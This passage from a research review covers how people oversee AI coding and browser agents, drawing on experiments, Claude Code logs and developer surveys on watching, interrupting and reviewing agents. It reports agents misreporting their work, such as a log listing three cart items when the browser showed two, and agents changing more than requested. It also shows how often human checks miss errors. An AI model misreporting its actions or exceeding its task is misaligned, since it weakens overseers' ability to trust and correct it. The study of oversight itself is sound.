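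A likely reason is that finding a silent defect takes reading and thought. To find the refund error, for instance, a person has to reread the requirements, notice that refunds and cancellations are different, and work out a test that tells them apart. None of this takes much typing, and how fast people typed and how far they moved the cursor did not distinguish successes from misses.

But the extra time is partly a result of finding defects. A person who finds one still has to repair it and test the repair, and may wait while the agent makes the change, so some of the added time passes without typing. The result therefore doesn't show that someone who simply paused for longer would find more defects.

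Reviewers who look longer don't necessarily detect more faults. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed faulty code. Their eyes rested up to 60% longer on some passages when these were labelled as AI-written, although people had written all the code. The researchers deliberately didn't score whether participants found the faults, so it's unknown whether the extra looking helped. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, eye movements weren't a reliable guide to detection.

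### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure might make people check the agent's next piece of work more carefully, but that one success is enough to restore their trust in the agent. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

This evidence is weak because the 11 tasks came from only six people. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty. But participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If the effect of a failure had merely worn off, the six people should have returned to about 39%, not dropped to 9%. Chance probably explains some of the drop.

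### Seeing what the code does

Reviewers can also run code to see what it does, but writing a test for every doubt is tedious. In an older experiment, *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) tried to make this easier by building a Python editor called LEAP. It shows the value of each variable next to the line that sets it and updates the values whenever the programmer edits the code. "Live" refers to these values, and the AI's suggestions were complete before anyone looked at them.

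One task was to find the most common pair of neighboring letters in a text and, in a tie, choose the pair that comes first in the alphabet. None of the five suggestions handled ties correctly. With an ordinary editor, a programmer who ran a suggestion would see only one pair of letters and might assume it was right. LEAP also showed the count for every pair, so the programmer could see that two pairs were tied.

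Eight people used LEAP, and nine used the same editor with a button for running the code instead. In this task and another about analyzing data on dogs, everyone with LEAP judged the suggestions correctly. In the other group, three people accepted code that got ties wrong, and three ran out of time in the dog task before they could decide which suggestions worked. Five of the eight LEAP users found the tie problem by looking at the values inside the program, compared with one of the nine people in the other group.

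In each task, though, there were three failures against none, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. The results therefore don't establish that LEAP prevents mistakes, although the way its users found the problem makes a benefit plausible. LEAP also made the dog task less mentally demanding, but not the task with the letters, perhaps because people who had noticed the tie problem then had to fix it.

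One person who accepted a faulty code suggestion cited its comments as a main reason. The suggestion began with a comment that ties would be settled alphabetically, but the code didn't do this. Running the code on an example with a tie would have exposed the error.

Tests written by the AI can serve a similar purpose. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), participants who received such tests reported less mental effort when evaluating AI-written code, because the tests gave them concrete cases to reason about. Less effort doesn't necessarily mean that people catch more errors.

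### Checking an agent's trace

When an agent has worked on websites instead of code, the reviewer may have nothing to rerun and depends more on the trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of how people use traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants used Magentic-UI, a browser agent that lists its steps next to screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could watch the agent, take over or review its work afterwards. The final result was wrong in 16 of 31 completed attempts:

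| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe website | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items in the cart, but the browser showed only two.

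The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, whose residents pay less. Two people noticed, one because the agent had asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. In the second case, watching live exposed an assumption that other reviewers missed, but one case can't show how often that happens.

For the second study, the researchers prepared three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps in order, a text with citations that explained the answer and linked to screenshots, and a specification that listed the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants looked at completed tasks and decided whether the answers were correct.

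| Summary | Right judgment when the answer was wrong | Right judgment when the answer was correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The flowchart, which puts the most emphasis on process, had the lowest rate for wrong answers. An agent can take sensible steps and still misread a price in one of them. However, each kind of summary had its own three tasks, so part of the difference may come from the tasks.

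The third study tested an interface that combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it led to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
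| All judgments that were right | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

*Counts worked out from the published averages.*

People caught the same number of wrong answers with both interfaces. The new interface's slight gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. People seemed to find errors faster with it, but with so few participants, the true difference could be anything from a large time saving to none. The new interface also made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

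The check marks are a likely cause of that confidence. They followed the agent's own record, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed a green check mark next to it. A specification that another program had checked against the screenshots might have a different effect, but the study didn't include one.

### Drawing the finished run as a workflow

*From Review to Reuse* describes an experiment with another way of showing a finished run. The researchers' program, Trace2Flow, turns the trace into a diagram of connected steps. A reviewer can rerun each step or open it to see its inputs and outputs. Twenty regular users of AI agents judged whether completed tasks had succeeded, sometimes with only a chat window and the output files and sometimes with the diagram as well.

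Every run contained an error. In two tasks, the agent misread or failed to follow the request. In the other two, the written prompt didn't match what the user needed, which participants knew from a description of the situation.

| Error | Judged correctly with chat only | Judged correctly with the workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes a fictional town in a CV for a European one | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
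| Agent adds old customer reviews that it should have filtered out | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| Prompt sends relevant and irrelevant articles to the wrong places | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Prompt leaves out a separate sheet for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Both agent errors | 2 of 11 (18%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Both prompt errors | 5 of 12 (42%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| All errors | 7 of 23 (30%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

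The diagram helped most when the error changed the diagram's shape. In the book task, participants could see branches for the first and second sheets but none for the third. The fictional town did not change the diagram, because the steps for screening a CV look the same whether or not the town exists. To catch that error, a reviewer had to question a fact inside a document. For the error with the old reviews, the diagram showed that the agent had read the stored reviews and then not used them, but most people overlooked the missing connection.

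People who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions, while those who compared sources, such as the prompt with the output or a rerun step with the final result, were right in 17 of 23. One participant wrongly accepted the CV screening because there were three CVs in the folder and three entries in the results. Some people may have compared sources because they already suspected an error, so telling everyone to compare them might help less than these figures suggest.

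Since every run contained an error, the gain with the diagram could also come from participants being more suspicious in general. The experiment also mixes watching with review, because all participants watched a replay of the run before judging it, in a chat window that listed the main steps and the agent's current activity. Watching that list was clearly not enough for most of the people who had only the chat, but its effect is unknown because nobody judged the runs without it.

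*For the record*, a review of tools that turn spoken consultations into medical notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers did far better here than in the programming studies, perhaps because many wrong words are obvious in context and a clinician who was in the room can check the note against memory. Omissions may be harder to catch than wrong words, since nothing in the note draws attention to them. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

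## What users do in practice

Usage logs, surveys and interviews show how often people watch an agent work, step in and review its output. Nearly all of this evidence comes from programmers who use coding agents. It suggests that experienced users step in during a small share of runs and do much of their checking afterwards. Researchers can't calculate what share of errors people catch in everyday work, because nobody knows how many errors the output contains.

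### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses Claude Code logs from late 2025 and early 2026. In these logs, a turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. Under full auto-approval, the agent runs without manual approval.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
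| Sessions with full auto-approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | about 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

Anthropic attributes both increases to a change in strategy. Users who review each action before it runs can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run have to interrupt it instead. Some of the extra interruptions may therefore be replacing refusals, rather than showing that users notice more errors than before.

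The experienced users may also have differed from newer users from the start. Everyone in these data had signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published the figures in February averaged about five a day. Manual approval was the default at the time, so new users had to change a setting to avoid it. Auto mode is now the default, so a user who runs a session without manual approval may not have chosen to give the agent more freedom.

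A higher interruption rate per turn doesn't necessarily mean closer attention, because turns differ in length. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that Claude took about 5 actions per prompt when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and about 12 when they seemed to be an expert. If new and experienced users of the tool differed in the same way, interruptions would fall from 1 per 100 actions (5% of turns ÷ 5 actions per turn) to 0.75 (9% ÷ 12). This is only an illustration, because expertise in a task isn't the same as experience with Claude Code.

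### Why people interrupt

Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason. These were the most common:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% |
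| To change the requirements | 5% |

Only the first reason clearly includes correcting mistakes, and it also covers information that the user forgot to give. If experienced users interrupt for these reasons in the same proportions, they interrupt to correct the agent or add context in about 3 of every 100 turns (32% of 9%).

How often people interrupt an agent is a poor measure of whether they watch it or catch its errors. A programmer who returns from a phone call and finds the agent still running after 20 minutes may stop it without reading any of its output. Another may read every step and never interrupt, either because nothing looks wrong or because they save their corrections for the next prompt. Some users also interrupt because they see a problem where there is none.

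Between August and December 2025, Anthropic staff went from an average of 5.4 interventions per Claude Code session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have had less to correct, but they may also have paid less attention.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of real coding-agent sessions, comes closer to recording errors that people noticed. It counts "user pushback", which includes corrections, rejections and reports that the output is broken, even when they come after a turn has ended. In one session, noticing an error didn't get it fixed, because the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's corrections.

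Pushback reveals only the errors someone noticed and mentioned. The sample may also be too favorable. *AgentLogs* (2026), which describes a larger collection, points out that SWE-chat depends on developers who install a logging tool and save its records with their code, and that this biases the sample toward successful outcomes.

### How much developers watch

The highest figure for live watching comes from a study in which a researcher was present. In *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025), 19 Microsoft developers used Cursor's agent on 33 real issues (bug reports, feature requests and similar tasks) in open-source projects they had worked on before. They followed the agent live for 84% of their prompts and stopped it early for 11%. They reviewed its changes or explanations after 75% of its responses.

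Most of these developers watched the run and then reviewed the result, but for 23% of prompts, watching was their only check. Because they had already seen which files the agent searched and read, they went back to check this after only 7% of responses. This fits the earlier complaints about hidden file names.

The 84% figure probably overstates how closely people watch. The category for following the agent live also included just waiting for it. Most participants had never used such an agent, and all of them were thinking aloud in front of an observer.

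*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports very different findings, based on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, and most used agents every day. The developers rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative. Those who did mostly skimmed it.

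These developers noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run or conversation. One said that after 30 minutes to an hour, the agent began doing things the developer hadn't asked for. Watching for long runs doesn't help someone catch a mistake in a quick one, such as a misread date.

Stepping in didn't always help. One developer found that giving an agent the right context midway did not get it back on track, so they had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start over. In that case, catching the error early saves the time the rest of the run would have taken, but the work already done is still lost. Newer agents may respond better to corrections.

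Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers skipped monitoring because they gave agents small tasks. The agents finished quickly, and the results were easy to check. If so, the same developers might monitor longer runs more closely.

### What developers count as a review

These 17 developers discussed reviewing finished work more than any other form of oversight, but how carefully they reviewed it varied widely. One read and approved every line of serious production code. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes whose design didn't matter. Several treated passing tests as proof that code was correct.

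One developer, who had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, said they had reviewed every line and the code "looked legit". This developer could truthfully report a complete review in a survey, but they would have struggled to find a mistake that only an experienced Go programmer would recognize. The experiments on finished code showed that even people who know the language miss many silent defects.

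Like Tidewave's makers, the developers felt they had to reread all the code after each fix, because the agent might have changed something else.

### Why some people let agents run

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about oversight. They recruited people through professional contacts and online communities, so the sample may overrepresent those with strong opinions about agents. Respondents could choose several approaches:

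| Approach | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary | 69.2% |
| Check the result once the agent has finished | 52.3% |
| Set limits before it starts | 50.5% |
| Let it run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Watch which files it reads | 26.2% |

The first and fourth rows add up to more than 100%, so at least 10 of the 107 people must have chosen both. They may supervise some tasks closely and leave others alone, or interrupt only when they notice something unusual.

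Their reasons were mostly practical. About 70% watch more closely when the work is important or risky, and 32% pay less attention once the agent has proved reliable. One interviewee lets the agent write unit tests unsupervised as long as it stays inside one folder, where it can do little harm. Another said that with three hours left to deliver something, they would read nothing and just test the result before shipping it.

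Even people who want to follow a run may give up. In the survey, 42% said they sometimes skip some or all of the agent's reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee felt that following the agent too closely would make them its maintainer rather than someone who benefits from it.

### Comparing logs, surveys and interviews

*From Delegation to Action Approval*, the survey of 203 developers from August and September 2026, found that 57% watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. In another survey, 69% told Salerno and colleagues that they interrupt or redirect agents. These figures are shares of people rather than turns, so they are compatible with the logs, in which even experienced users interrupt only 9% of turns. A developer who interrupts one turn in eleven would correctly say that they interrupt when necessary.

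The difference between the observed developers and the interviewed ones is harder to explain. Newcomers with an observer beside them have good reason to watch, while daily users have seen hundreds of runs and have other work to do. Neither study followed the same people from their first weeks to regular use, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from experience.

People probably overstate how carefully they check. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, about 70% of respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read permission requests carefully. In Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The two studies involved different people in different situations, but the gap between what respondents reported and what testers did is large.

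Careful review of code is also a poor guide to how closely someone checks an agent's actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited the agent's actions. The diff won't show that an agent read a file of passwords, and many developers don't routinely check any other record.

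### When developers want the agent to check in

Many developers would rather have the agent pause at certain points than watch it continuously. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The most common worry, shared by 13 of the 21, was subtle bugs that pass review.

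In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted a pause when instructions were ambiguous. Their reasons for stepping in were mostly about direction:

- The agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way (65%).
- It had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%).
- It had changed more than requested (51%).
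- It was about to modify files it should not touch (35%).
- It was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%).

On this point, the survey results broadly match the Claude Code logs, in which missing context and corrections were also the most common reason for interruptions. Developers' preferences also fit their experience, as those who had stepped in because of a misunderstanding were more likely to want a pause when instructions were ambiguous (66% against 40%).

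Agents already provide some of these pauses. On complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request and 11% were to get approval. Anthropic cautions that some of these questions may be unnecessary or come at the wrong moment. The questions also depend on the agent recognizing its uncertainty, so an agent that confidently reads 03/04 as the 4th of March won't ask which date the user meant.

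### One part at a time or the whole issue

Developers can also create checkpoints by dividing the work themselves. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, some gave the agent the whole issue to solve. Others split the issue into parts and moved on to the next part only when satisfied with the last.

| | One part at a time | Whole issue at once |
|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved | 83% | 38% |
| Average number of prompts per issue | 11.0 | 7.0 |
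| Developer also read existing code themselves | 15 of 18 issues | 9 of 15 issues |
| Prompts for code changes that included expert knowledge | 64% | 47% |

*The success rates leave out issues that developers abandoned for unrelated reasons.*

The difference in success is large, but participants chose their own approach. Splitting an issue takes some idea of how to solve it, so those who worked in parts may have understood the problem better from the start. There could also be a bias in the other direction, since one developer said they handed over self-contained issues whole and gave more guidance on those that involved several parts of the code. If others did the same, they used the incremental approach on the harder issues.

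Working in parts may also have helped because developers who worked this way more often told the agent things it could not learn from the issue, such as the project's conventions. Across both approaches, developers succeeded on 14 of 22 issues when they supplied such knowledge and on 2 of 7 when they didn't.

An issue counted as resolved if the developer was satisfied enough to submit the fix, sometimes after further tests or configuration, so a fix with an unnoticed defect could count. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was current in early 2025. Today's agents can complete many more issues in a single attempt, which has probably narrowed the gap. The controlled experiments on midway checks are better evidence that checking along the way saves time, because participants did not choose the schedule, but they showed no clear gain in errors caught.

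### Longer runs and several agents at once

Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th-percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. A 45-second turn is easy to watch, but 45 minutes is long enough for a viewer's attention to decline as far as it usually does during sustained monitoring (the vigilance decrement).

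Even shorter turns take a long time to read. Anthropic found that a prompt produces about 2,400 words of output on average, which takes 10 minutes to read at 4 words a second. In expert sessions, the average was about 3,200 words, or 13 minutes. Users make only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. They learn of the rest only by watching or reviewing the work.

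People seem to be involved in a smaller share of an agent's actions when tasks are more complex. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in at most 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. Anthropic notes that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

A programmer who runs several agents in parallel cannot follow everything they write. If three agents each produce 2,400 words, the programmer has 30 minutes of reading for a single round of prompts. While the programmer reads one agent's output, another agent may make a mistake the programmer would have noticed by watching it.

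*ParallelPilot* (2026) presents a tool, based on interviews with 14 people, for developers who run several AI agents at once. It helps them plan parallel work, track it and decide which agent to attend to first. In a controlled study with 16 participants, people completed more tasks with the tool, ran more agents at once and spent less effort tracking them. But some felt less familiar with the code once the tool did the tracking for them. Participants knew when an agent needed them but not always how to steer it. The reported gains are in output and effort, so people may have completed more tasks without catching more of the errors in them.

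Divided attention may also make people less strict when they review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, half the developers agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found monitoring agents alongside other work more demanding were slightly more likely to agree (a correlation of 0.24). This doesn't show which came first, since poorly understood code could itself make monitoring harder.

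People who use cloud agents, which run on a remote server, may do all their steering between runs. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) describes how this works on GitHub. A developer assigns an issue to the Copilot agent, which opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it becomes part of the project. Reviewers leave comments, and the agent responds in a new session. In one example, a person stepped in twice, first with a general comment and then with several on particular lines, so the work took three sessions.

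*AgentLogs* covers 635,886 cloud-agent sessions for 363,624 tasks, or about 1.7 sessions per task. At least a quarter of the tasks had only one session, because two per task would total more than 727,000. A single session could mean that the reviewer found nothing wrong, fixed the code by hand or never looked at it. GitHub keeps a record of the agent's thoughts and actions in each session, but that record doesn't show whether anyone read it.
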